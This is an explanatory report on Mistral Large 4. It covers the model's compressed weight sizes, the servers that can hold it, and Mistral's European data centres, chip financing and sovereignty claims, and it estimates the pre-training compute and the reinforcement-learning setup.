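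Each group needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per parameter. Large 4 would take up about 590 GB if all of it were in NVFP4, but the version Mistral released takes up 610 GB. According to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), which draws on the model card, this version uses NVFP4 only for the experts and 8 bits for the other layers. Using the previous section's parameter estimates, the experts' 1,030 billion parameters take up 579 GB at 4.5 bits and the other 20 billion add 20 GB at 8 bits, for a total of 599 GB. Storing some layers in 16 bits, as Medium 3.5 does with its image encoder and output layer, could account for the remaining 11 GB.

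Mistral released two sets of weights, one in 8 bits (FP8) and one in NVFP4. Unsloth and ggml-org, which is behind a popular program for running models on personal computers, have converted them to other formats. Digital Matters lists these sizes:

| Version | Published by | Size | Average bits per parameter (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | ggml-org, Unsloth | 2.1 TB | 16 |
| FP8 | Mistral | 1.06 TB | 8.1 |
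| Q4_K_M ("4-bit") | ggml-org | 635 GB | 4.8 |
| NVFP4 | Mistral | 610 GB | 4.6 |
| Q2_K ("2-bit") | ggml-org | 381 GB | 2.9 |
| UD-IQ1_S ("1-bit") | Unsloth | 233 GB | 1.8 |

The BF16 version is twice the size of the FP8 one but no more precise, because its publishers made it by converting Mistral's 8-bit numbers to a 16-bit format.

### What compression costs in quality

Mistral reports that the NVFP4 version is as accurate as FP8 on the tests in its model card, according to Digital Matters. That may not hold for uses the tests don't cover. For the earlier Large 3, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* recommends the NVFP4 version because it performs about as well as FP8 and uses less memory. However, it performed worse on texts of more than about 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the advertised window, and the guide tells users to switch to FP8 for those. It also did slightly worse on images, probably because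 the developers had adjusted the compression mainly on text.

Large 4 may not have these problems. Mistral has had almost a year to improve its methods, and keeping the layers outside the experts at 8 bits should help. Anyone who plans to use the compressed version for long documents or images should test it on those first, because a good average score on short questions could hide such problems.

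The 2-bit and 1-bit versions discard much more. Digital Matters gives their sizes but no measurements of the loss, so these versions are best treated as experiments.

### Which servers can hold the model

Nvidia's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that the largest models no longer fit on one machine with all their weights in GPU memory, and shows how to split the Chinese model GLM-5.3 between two DGX Stations, Nvidia's desk-side computers. Large 4 usually runs on servers with eight data-centre GPUs each. The next table subtracts the size of the weights from the memory figures that Digital Matters collected.

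| Eight-GPU server | GPU memory | Left after FP8 | Left after NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | 518 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | 830 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,100 GB | about 1,040 GB | about 1,490 GB |

In theory, the H200 server can hold the 8-bit weights, but that leaves only 68 GB, or 8.5 GB per GPU, for the cache, intermediate results and software overhead. vLLM's instructions therefore call for two such servers, with 16 GPUs, to run the FP8 version. Large 3 fits on one server in the same format, so a company that bought a single H200 server for Large 3 cannot simply replace it with the full version of Large 4.

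For a single server, the instructions use eight B300s for the FP8 version and eight B200s for the NVFP4 version. Both GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. For Large 3, vLLM could also run the NVFP4 version on older GPUs, using a slower method. AMD's MI350X is another option. A server of eight has up to 2.3 TB of memory, and a 4-bit version of the model for AMD chips takes up about 578 GB.

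Only part of the leftover memory is available for the cache. On eight B200s, vLLM loads about 82 GB of NVFP4 weights onto each GPU, slightly more than an eighth of the file. Each GPU has 180 GB, and the Hugging Face example lets the software use 85% of it. That leaves about 71 GB per GPU, or 570 GB across the server. This would hold about eight texts of a million tokens if Large 4's cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, or three if it were as large as Small 3.2's. In practice, somewhat fewer would fit, because intermediate results also need memory.

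Mistral's compressed version can also run on four recent GPUs, as Stanciuc reported at the release. Four B200s have 720 GB of memory, so loading the weights would leave only 110 GB. Four B300s have about 1,050 GB and would leave 440 GB, which is much more practical for long texts or many users.

Even the 2-bit version takes up 381 GB, far more memory than most personal computers have. CodeReport Global says running it requires about 512 GB of memory shared between an Apple computer's processor and graphics chip. Digital Matters estimates that renting suitable data-centre hardware costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, and that a rented eight-GPU server would have to produce about 17,000 output tokens per second, day and night, to match Mistral's price. It recommends running the model privately only when data cannot leave an organization's own systems.

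## The chips and data centres in Europe

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs, though the model can run on a single server with eight. Mistral said in its October announcement that the training GPUs were in its "own datacenters in Europe". It owns chips in Europe, but other companies own the buildings that house them, and Mistral has not named the site where it trained the model.

### Inside a Grace Blackwell rack

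Nvidia sells two versions of Grace Blackwell, GB200 and the newer GB300, and Mistral has both. The first GB200 racks arrived in July 2025 and the first GB300 equipment in December, according to the timeline in *The frontier AI cloud*, Mistral's page advertising its computing service. Mistral does not appear to have said which version it used for Large 4.

Both versions have 18 trays per rack, each with four GPUs and two Grace central processors. Nine more trays contain switches that link all 72 GPUs to one another. Each GPU can send 900 GB per second over these links while receiving the same amount. Traffic to other racks goes through a separate network that is 9 to 18 times slower, typically carrying 50 or 100 GB per second for each GPU in each direction.

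The difference matters for a mixture of experts because each token's data often has to travel to experts on other GPUs and back. If all the experts in a layer are in the same rack, this traffic stays on the fast links. Mistral has not described how it divided the model among its racks.

| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Grace processors | 36 | 36 |
| GPU memory | about 13 TB | about 20 TB |
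| Combined speed of the links between GPUs, both directions | 130 TB per second | 130 TB per second |
| Power draw | about 120 kW | about 130 to 140 kW |

A GB200 rack has enough GPU memory for 12 copies of Large 4's 8-bit weights. Training needs far more memory than running the model, because the software also stores the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, or about 17 TB for Large 4, more than one GB200 rack can hold.

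An ordinary rack of servers draws around 10 kW, and fans can cool it. A Grace Blackwell rack takes up the same floor space but needs liquid cooling and far more electricity, which many older data centres cannot supply. The 3,800 GPUs would fill about 53 racks and draw between 6 and 7.5 MW, not counting the cooling equipment.

### Where Mistral trained Large 4

The most likely training site is Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 km south of Paris. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) described it in May as Mistral's existing 40 MW training site. The article also reported plans for a second site nearby, at Les Ulis, but it has only 10 MW and Mistral intended to use it for inference (running finished models) from the third quarter of 2026. A third site, in Sweden, will not open until 2027.

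Mistral's wording leaves some doubt about whether the model was trained at a single site. The October announcement uses the plural "datacenters", and the post that accompanied the weights mentions only "European infrastructure". Developers usually keep a pre-training run at one site because the GPUs have to combine their corrections after every batch, and long distances slow this down. The plural may refer to other work on the model, such as reinforcement learning, or to Mistral's facilities in general.

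Mistral chose Bruyères-le-Châtel in February 2025, according to Quartz. The GB200 racks were handling customers' requests by February 2026, and the first outside customers for the computing service arrived in March. Mistral expected a large group of GB300s to start running there in the second quarter. If pre-training took two months, as Franzen reported, it could have started well after that and still finished before the October preview.

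The published GPU counts for the site are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 the news site BeBeez reported that Mistral would bring 18,000 GB200 GPUs online there by the end of the year. In June 2026 NVIDIA wrote that Mistral's first deployment was already running with "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems". But in March 2026 seven banks had agreed to finance 13,800 GB300 GPUs at the same site, and their law firm, Linklaters, put Mistral's total powered capacity at 44 MW, including the new GPUs.

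The two groups together would draw about 55 MW even without cooling, well over 44 MW. The 18,000 GB200s would fill 250 racks and draw about 30 MW, and the 13,800 GB300s would fill 192 racks and draw at least 25 MW. Perhaps Mistral bought fewer GB200s than planned once the GB300 became available, and Nvidia repeated the planned figure. The figure of 13,800 is better supported because it comes from loan documents, and the banks were paying for a specific number of chips.

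By either count, Mistral trained its largest model on fewer than half of its GPUs. The 3,800 it used are 28% of the GB300s that the banks financed.

### Who owns the building, the chips and the power supply

The data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel belongs to Eclairion, a French company that rents out space, electricity and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. Eclairion is part of the group High Performance Capital, and the investment firm Tikehau Capital had put €160 million into it by early 2025, according to the trade publication DCD. The site has room for up to 60 MW in separate modules, which can take racks of 30 to 200 kW. Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* lists Mistral as a tenant.

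Mistral bought the chips largely with borrowed money. The loan of about $830 million was its first debt since its founding in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026), which cites Reuters. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, confirms the amount and gives it as about $720 million plus €94 million. The loan comes to roughly $60,000 per GPU, which differs from the purchase price because the loan also covers installation, operation and maintenance, and Mistral may have paid part of the cost from its own funds.

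Linklaters calls the loan the first "limited recourse" financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. The lenders in such a loan are repaid mainly from the income and equipment of one project and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. They normally take the equipment as security, so the banks could probably seize or sell the GPUs if Mistral stopped paying. Five of the seven banks are French (Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis). The others are HSBC, which lent through its continental European subsidiary, and Japan's MUFG.

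Linklaters describes the electricity as "decarbonised", which is plausible in France, where nuclear plants produce most of the power. Mistral does not appear to have named its electricity supplier or claimed to own any power plants.

Mistral's newer sites also rely on other companies' buildings. In February 2026, Mistral announced a €1.2 billion data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, with the Swedish company EcoDataCenter. Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre* reports that EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate it. Datacenter Forum (2026) describes the sum as a joint investment, so Mistral may not be paying all of it. In France, the American company Digital Realty will host a 10 MW Mistral cluster on its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*). This is probably the Les Ulis project, since the size,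 area and date match.

Mistral raised another €3 billion by selling shares in September 2026. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, it called this the largest such round for a European technology company. The money came too late to buy the chips that trained Large 4, but it will help pay for expansion. Mistral wants 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. The last figure is about 23 times the 44 MW it had in the spring.

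### From renting chips to renting them out

Mistral used to train its models on other companies' machines. BeBeez names Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as its earlier suppliers. In April 2025 CoreWeave, another American cloud company, announced that Mistral was one of the first customers for its Grace Blackwell racks. Mistral therefore had experience with this type of hardware a few months before its own racks arrived.

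The first plan for Bruyères-le-Châtel relied on an outside cloud company, Fluidstack, which announced in March 2025 that it would build the cluster with Eclairion and deliver it to Mistral that year. By September, BeBeez was naming the French provider Scaleway as the partner instead. Mistral now presents the service as its own, with its own software for assigning work to the GPUs and watching for faults.

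A company that rents GPUs avoids a large purchase and can move to newer chips when its contract ends, but its supplier can raise the price or give the machines to someone else. Buying makes more sense for a company that can keep its chips busy for years, because loan payments continue even when the chips are idle.

Mistral is now renting out some of its computing capacity. In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's European capacity to develop AI and run its cloud services. The agreement is worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Gide notes that Mistral will also make capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel available to Nvidia, already its chip supplier and a shareholder. These contracts bring in money to repay loans, but also mean some of Europe's "sovereign"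 computing capacity will serve American companies.

### The sovereignty argument

Mistral presents Large 4 as a model for customers who worry about depending on foreign technology. Its case has roughly five steps:

1. Mistral trained the model in Europe.
2. It used machines that it owns.
3. It offers a European service under European law.
4. That service does not depend on other digital service providers.
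5. Therefore, nobody outside Europe can cut a customer off.

Mistral makes the first four claims in its announcement. It does not state the fifth outright, but it warns security teams that losing a model during an incident can itself be a critical risk.

The claim that the model was trained in Europe is the easiest to accept, even without the name of the site, but the location has little effect on whether customers keep access. A finished model is a set of files that works the same way wherever its developer trained it. The location matters more for the next model, because a foreign government could order an American cloud company to stop a training run but has no such direct power over a French company using its own chips in France.

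Owning its GPUs gives Mistral more control than renting them would, because no cloud provider can reassign them. Mistral still needs Eclairion for space, power and cooling, and it has to keep up its loan payments. These are ordinary commercial risks, and Eclairion and most of the lenders are French.

The claim about European law applies only to the service that Mistral runs in Europe. Customers can also use the model in other regions, and Mistral offers its models through partners such as Microsoft. American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in Europe. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), processing on Mistral's own regional service stays in the region the customer chooses, except for limited transfers to subcontractors that may take place elsewhere.

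The fourth claim is the weakest, although it may be literally true. Mistral can run the service without renting servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are probably the kind of companies meant by "digital service providers". But Mistral still depends on Nvidia for the GPUs, the links between them and much of the software that runs them. La Clé Publique objects that the supplier of the critical chips is still American.

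US export law covers advanced Nvidia chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. The US has aimed its chip controls mainly at China, and Mistral has been able to buy thousands of GPUs. If the US blocked those sales, the chips already in France would keep working. Nvidia has said that its chips have no remote off switch. But Mistral could have trouble getting spare parts and software updates, and it could hardly grow from 44 MW to 1 GW. Nvidia reports that Foxconn and the French company Bull will build racks for its next generation of chips in the Czech Republic and France, but the chips will still be American technology and subject to US export law.

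Some of Mistral's funding is foreign too. Samsung led the September share sale, with the American firm PSG Equity and a European fund as co-leads. Funds managed by BlackRock joined as new investors, and existing shareholders including Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also took part. The sale raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so the investors bought at most about 14% of the company. That stake does not suggest foreign control, but it excludes the shares American investors already owned. The bank loan relied more on European funders than the share sale did.

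Mistral defines sovereignty more narrowly than complete independence. Under its definition, a customer's data must stay within the customer's boundaries, the customer must be able to control and adapt the model, the computing power must be private and predictable, and the customer must be able to audit the finished system. A company can meet all four conditions with American chips. The definition is reasonable for a bank or a factory choosing software this year, but it does not address a government's concern about where the next generation of chips will come from.

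### When Anthropic withdrew two models

In June 2026, customers of the American company Anthropic lost access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, overnight. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered the company, in a letter dated 12 June, to stop foreign nationals from using them. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the letter the most aggressive federal intervention so far against a leading AI company. ABC News reported the withdrawal within about a day in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

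Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and called the US order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Anthropic may have gone further than the order required because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality. The European Commission responded that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The models returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare on American AI licensing.

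Mistral's supporters can cite this as the risk they had described. A government that European customers could not vote out or easily challenge in court made two products unavailable with almost no notice. Even an interruption of less than three weeks would be serious for a hospital or a security team that had built its work around one of the models.

Critics can point out that the United States did this with export controls, which also govern Mistral's supply of chips. A ban on chip sales would affect Mistral more slowly, because it would not switch off a model that was already running, but it could stop the company from replacing old equipment or training a much larger model.

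Mistral's best reply is that a downloaded model keeps working. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) explains that companies can run the model on their own hardware, behind their own firewalls. Neither Mistral nor a foreign government can then turn it off remotely. Customers still need a licence that allows their intended use and suitable servers, which will probably contain Nvidia or AMD chips. Those who only use Mistral's online service do not have this protection, though they could download the weights in advance as a backup.

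This protection comes from the open weights and would be the same if Mistral had trained Large 4 in Texas. Chinese models with open weights offer the same protection, and in August Mistral began offering one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its European servers. A European customer whose only requirement is a model that nobody can withdraw could therefore choose a Chinese one, unless they distrust the developer or have to avoid Chinese suppliers.

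Training in Europe matters more over several years, because the October 2026 model that customers download will fall behind as other companies release better ones. With its data centres in Europe, Mistral can train replacements without renting from an American cloud provider, as long as it can buy the chips.

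## The pre-training run on 3,800 GPUs

The number of GPUs and the reported length of the run suggest that training Large 4 took between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Franzen and CNBC, which Slashdot's *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model* (2026) quotes, both reported that the run lasted roughly two months. Both articles appeared on the day of the launch and gave the rounded figure of 4,000 GPUs, so they probably rely on the same briefing and do little to confirm each other.

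### What "trained from scratch" means

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are no better than guesses. If Large 4 has the same 131,072-token vocabulary as Large 3, the untrained model gave each token a probability of about 1 in 131,072, which means a penalty of about 11.8 per token. Large models usually finish pre-training with an average penalty below 2.

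Two alternatives save computation by starting from parameters that are already trained. In continued pre-training, a developer takes a finished model and trains it on more text. In "upcycling", the developer copies the feed-forward layers of an ordinary model into every expert of a new mixture of experts, then trains the copies until they differ. Either way, the new model inherits much of the old one's design, and its licence if the old model belonged to someone else. Starting from a Chinese model would have been awkward for a company that sells independence from foreign technology.

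"Trained from scratch" refers only to the starting parameters. A model trained from scratch can still learn from text that other models wrote, and many do. In its release post, Mistral says Large 4 has "clear lineage from inception to release", but without a list of the training data, nobody outside the company can check the data's lineage.

Outsiders can partly check whether Mistral started from an existing model's parameters. Large 4's experts are about 57% larger than Large 3's, so Mistral cannot simply have continued training the old model. Kimi K2 has a similar total size but 384 experts in each layer, compared with Large 4's 128. These differences do not prove that Mistral started from scratch, because a trained model can be enlarged or rearranged. A better test would compare Large 4's released parameters with those of older models, since a model that continues from another usually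 keeps a detectable resemblance to it.

Mistral also trained Large 3 from scratch, according to IntuitionLabs. The announcement gives few details about how the training setup differed for Large 4, apart from the new chips. It says Mistral used the same training and reinforcement learning environment that it offers customers through Forge, its service for customizing models. It doesn't give the settings, such as how Mistral divided the model among its GPUs or how much text went into each batch.

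### Dividing the work among thousands of GPUs

A single GPU would need more than 600 years to do what 3,800 did in two months. It also could not hold the model during training, which takes about 17 TB of memory with a common method, because a GPU in a GB200 rack has only about 180 GB. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work among GPUs.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different texts at the same time. Pipeline parallelism divides each copy by layers, so one group of GPUs handles the first layers and passes its results to the next group. Expert parallelism divides individual layers by spreading their experts across GPUs.

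One plausible arrangement for Large 4 combines all three. Suppose each copy of the model occupies four racks, with a quarter of the layers in each, and the software uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack so that the 128 experts in each layer divide evenly. Each GPU then holds two experts from every layer in its rack. A copy takes up 256 GPUs, so 3,800 GPUs hold about 15 copies. If the software spreads the 17 TB evenly, each GPU stores about 66 GB, which leaves more than half of its memory for intermediate results.

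Training on one batch of text then goes as follows:

1. Each of the 15 copies receives a different share of the batch.
2. The first rack of each copy runs its tokens through the first quarter of the layers and sends the results to the second rack, and so on to the fourth.
3. In every layer with experts, the tokens travel to the GPUs that hold their chosen experts, and the results travel back.
4. The fourth rack compares the predictions with the actual next tokens. The software then works backwards through the racks to calculate a correction for every parameter.
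5. The 15 copies average their corrections and all make the same change, so they remain identical.

Pipelines waste some time, because the fourth rack has nothing to do until the first three have finished with the first texts. The software reduces the wait by cutting each copy's share of the batch into small pieces and starting the next piece as soon as the first rack is free. In a simple pipeline with *p* stages and *m* pieces, the idle share is

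(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four racks and four pieces, the GPUs are idle 43% of the time. With 32 pieces the figure drops to about 9%.

### Why 72 linked GPUs help

Sending data to the experts and back produces by far the most traffic. After the attention layer, a token's list of numbers is on one GPU, and the router picks four experts that are probably on four other GPUs. The software sends each expert a copy of the list. The experts return four results, which the first GPU weights and adds up. Both transfers happen again in reverse when the software works backwards to calculate the corrections.

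Large 3's dimensions give an idea of the volume of data. A list of 7,168 numbers at 2 bytes each is about 14 KB, and four copies are 57 KB. The copies travel out and back in both the forward and backward passes, which comes to 229 KB per token in each layer with experts. Across 58 such layers, the total is 13.3 MB per token.

A Grace Blackwell GPU can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% of that speed, training processes about 2,500 tokens per second per GPU. The next table gives the traffic for each kind of parallelism in the arrangement with 15 copies, assuming batches of 63 million tokens, the size that DeepSeek-V3's training reached.

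| Method | What it divides | What the GPUs send | Estimated traffic from each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert parallelism | experts within a layer | tokens and the experts' results | 33 GB per second |
| Data parallelism | texts | corrections to the parameters | 2.3 GB per second |
| Pipeline parallelism | layers | tokens between racks | 0.2 GB per second |

The expert traffic would use about 4% of the 900 GB per second that the links inside a rack carry in each direction, but between a third and two thirds of the capacity of the slower network between racks. Software can hide part of the transfer delay by calculating while data is on its way, but an expert cannot start on a token before it arrives. A sensible layout therefore keeps the experts of a layer within one rack and sends only corrections and finished results between racks, since these are light enough for the slower network.

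DeepSeek had to work around this problem. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's previous-generation GPU for the Chinese market, in servers with only eight linked GPUs each. Its engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in every GPU for communication. With 64 or 72 GPUs on fast links, a developer can drop the restriction and use more of each chip for arithmetic.

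Nvidia has advertised a much larger benefit for Large 3, which Briski says in *NVIDIA Partners With Mistral AI to Accelerate New Family of Open Models* ran ten times as fast on a GB200 rack as on the older H200. The newer chip's peak speed at 4-bit is only about five times the older one's at 8-bit, so if the figure holds, faster links and memory must have contributed a good deal. But the figure comes from the company selling the racks and appears to describe running a finished model. Training is less likely to gain as much, because its large batches already keep the chips fairly busy.

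### Training with 8-bit numbers

Grace Blackwell GPUs do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers need half as much memory and data transfer. But training changes parameters in tiny steps, which 8-bit rounding can erase. In the usual 8-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.125. If a parameter is 1 and the correction is 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1, so even a thousand such corrections in a row would leave the parameter unchanged.

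Developers avoid this by keeping a more precise master copy of each parameter. The software adds every correction to the master copy and makes a fresh 8-bit version for the multiplications. After about 625 corrections of 0.0001 in the same direction, the master copy has risen from 1 to 1.0625, halfway to the next 8-bit number, and the 8-bit version then rounds up to 1.125. The software also adds up the products at higher precision, because rounding errors would otherwise build up over thousands of terms.

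DeepSeek-V3 showed early on that 8-bit training works for a very large model. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the multiplications but kept higher precision for sensitive parts such as the router and the output layer. In trials on smaller models, the average loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

Mistral does not appear to have said which number format it used to train Large 4. The most precise version it released is in 8 bits, which would fit with training in that format, but Mistral could just as well have trained in 16 bits and converted the model afterwards.

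### When a chip fails

All the copies have to finish their part of a batch before any can start the next, so one broken GPU can stop the other 3,799. Meta reported in 2024 that its training run for the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 3,800 would have 1.8 interruptions a day, or about 108 in two months.

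The standard remedy is to save the state of the training regularly and restart from the last save, known as a checkpoint. On average, a failure destroys half the work between two checkpoints, and restarting takes time too:

share of time lost ≈ failures per day × (half the interval + restart time) / 24 hours

If Mistral saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needed 15 minutes to restart, 1.8 failures a day would waste just under 4% of the run. With four hours between checkpoints, they would waste 17%. Saving constantly would be impractical, though, because each checkpoint of Large 4 would contain more than 10 TB.

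Grace Blackwell racks may fail more or less often than Meta's servers did. The racks were a new design with liquid cooling and thousands of internal cables, and a faulty switch can affect many GPUs at once. Using 64 GPUs per rack leaves eight spares that can replace broken ones without anyone moving hardware. If Mistral did this and counted only the active GPUs, it would have needed 59 or 60 racks rather than 53.

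Operators also try to find weak parts before they break. CoreWeave's case study *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* lists detailed monitoring among the features Mistral used on rented clusters, along with software that let training and inference share a cluster so that fewer GPUs would sit idle. The 2.5x speed-up is CoreWeave's figure for those rented clusters and doesn't show how efficiently Mistral later ran its own.

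### How much computation the run took

At full speed for 60 days, 3,800 GPUs would perform

3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 = 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

No training run reaches that, because GPUs wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Meta reported a utilisation of 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3, which is not a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, which is more like Large 4, took 2.66 million GPU hours to pre-train on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. A range of 20% to 40% seems fair for Mistral, and it gives 1.0 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bottom of that range is almost exactly the threshold for stricter duties in EU law.

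The amount of text follows from a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four more, half to calculate the parameter's correction and half to pass the error to earlier layers. With 50.5 billion active parameters, the best count for estimating computation, Large 4 could have processed between 33 and 65 trillion tokens.

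Those results depend on what "roughly two months" covers. Franzen and CNBC apply it to the whole training, which may include mid-training and some reinforcement learning. If pre-training took only 40 of the 60 days, the estimates fall by a third. Eight-bit arithmetic raises them.

| Assumption | Compute at full speed | Compute at 20–40% utilisation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 16-bit | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0–2.0 × 10²⁵ | 33–65 trillion |
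| 40 days, 16-bit | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.7–1.3 × 10²⁵ | 22–43 trillion |
| 60 days, 8-bit | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0–3.9 × 10²⁵ | 65–130 trillion |

The last row is probably too high. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, but the time chips spend waiting does not fall in proportion, so utilisation drops. DeepSeek-V3's training already used 8 bits for most of its multiplications, and its 35% of the 16-bit peak is about 17% of the 8-bit peak. If Mistral achieved the same utilisation on its newer chips, its run used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and processed 56 trillion tokens, which is within the range of the first row.

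The token counts of other models also make the highest estimates less likely. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. According to the InfoQ article *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026), the American start-up Reflection used 23.8 trillion for Beam, an open model it presented the day before Large 4. Mistral may have used more text than any of them, particularly because Large 4 covers so many languages, or trained on the same text several times. But 65 trillion tokens would be a lot, so either the utilisation was nearer 20% than 40% or part of the two months went to something other than pre-training. The most likely total is therefore in the lower half of the range, at 1.0 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

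Large 3's training compute is harder to estimate. The length of its training run does not seem to be public, and Mistral lists the training data as "Undisclosed" on the model's page at Nvidia, so neither way of estimating the compute is available. Its 3,000 H200 GPUs had a combined 16-bit peak of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a little under a third of the 9.5 × 10¹⁸ available for Large 4. The number of GPUs rose by only 27% between the two models, and the rest of the increase came from faster chips. At the same utilisation, the older cluster would have needed more than six months to complete Large 4's training run.

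### Was the hardware modest?

Before Large 4, Mistral already had a reputation for building capable models with relatively little compute. In February 2026 the host of The MAD Podcast (2026) introduced the company as proof that frontier models are possible "with a fraction of the compute of the US giants". Franzen reports that Mistral made a similar argument about Large 4, saying that the number of GPUs was modest next to the resources of the larger American laboratories. Franzen adds that exact comparisons are difficult because competitors do not publish their training compute in a uniform way.

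The argument compares the 3,800 GPUs Mistral used for one model with a laboratory's total resources, which also include those for experiments, other models and serving customers. Mistral itself had more than twice as many GPUs in France as it used for this model.

GPU counts are also misleading when the chips are from different generations. Meta's 16,384 H100s had only about 1.7 times the combined peak speed of Mistral's 3,800 Grace Blackwells. Total computation is a better measure, and several developers have published enough information to calculate it.

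| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Beam (2026) | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 50.5 billion | 33–65 trillion (estimate) | 1.0–2.0 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

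Training Large 4 took between a quarter and a half as much computation as Meta's model from 2024, but three to six times as much as the other three, which are all mixtures of experts. Two of those are Chinese models more than a year old, and their successors may well have taken more. In an interview that 褚 summarizes, Mensch said that China's leading laboratories have less computing power than the largest American companies but more than Mistral.

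Reflection, a start-up that had not released a model before, used more GPU time on reinforcement learning alone for Beam than Mistral used in the whole two months that Franzen reports for Large 4. Reflection ran 10,500 GB300 GPUs for four weeks on that stage, which is 294,000 days of GPU time, against about 228,000 for Mistral. During that stage, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) puts the company's June contract with SpaceX for GB300 capacity at $6.3 billion, more than seven times the loan that Mistral took out for its chips in France.

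Mistral is right that it used few GPUs for a model of this size, but the training was efficient only if it produced a better model than others got from the same amount of computation.

Mistral expects to train its next models on far more chips. In the statement quoted by Slashdot, Lample said the model will improve as Mistral expands its training capacity with the money from its September share sale. Mensch said that month that the computing power available for training could grow about 20-fold, according to 褚. Twenty times the hardware behind Large 4 would be 76,000 GPUs. They would draw 120 to 150 MW before cooling, which would just about fit within the 200 MW that Mistral wants by the end of 2027. A two-month run on all of them would use 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

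## Reinforcement learning between the preview and the released model

Mistral kept training Large 4 between the preview on 6 October and the release on 29 October 2026, and it reports only reinforcement learning for those weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28.3% to 41%. Its score on a broader index of nine tests rose from 25 to 26.

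### From a task to a change in the parameters

A coding task for reinforcement learning usually consists of an instruction, a copy of existing software, and a program that checks the result. The tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test on which Mistral reported the preview's score, have the same parts. One of the tasks listed in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* is to give fd, a program that finds files, a new way to sort its results. According to Epoch AI, a hand-written program checks how the changed software behaves, so any solution that works can pass.

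The model writes a command, and software called a harness runs it on an isolated machine and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, perhaps to open a file, change a line or run the tests. An attempt ends when the model marks the task as finished or runs out of time. The checker then gives a score *r*, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

In the group method described earlier, the software subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and changes the parameters to increase

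Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) Σₜ ln *p*ᵢₜ

Here *r̄* is the group's average score, and *p*ᵢₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t* of attempt *i*. Only tokens the model wrote count, so it does not learn to imitate the output of its tools.

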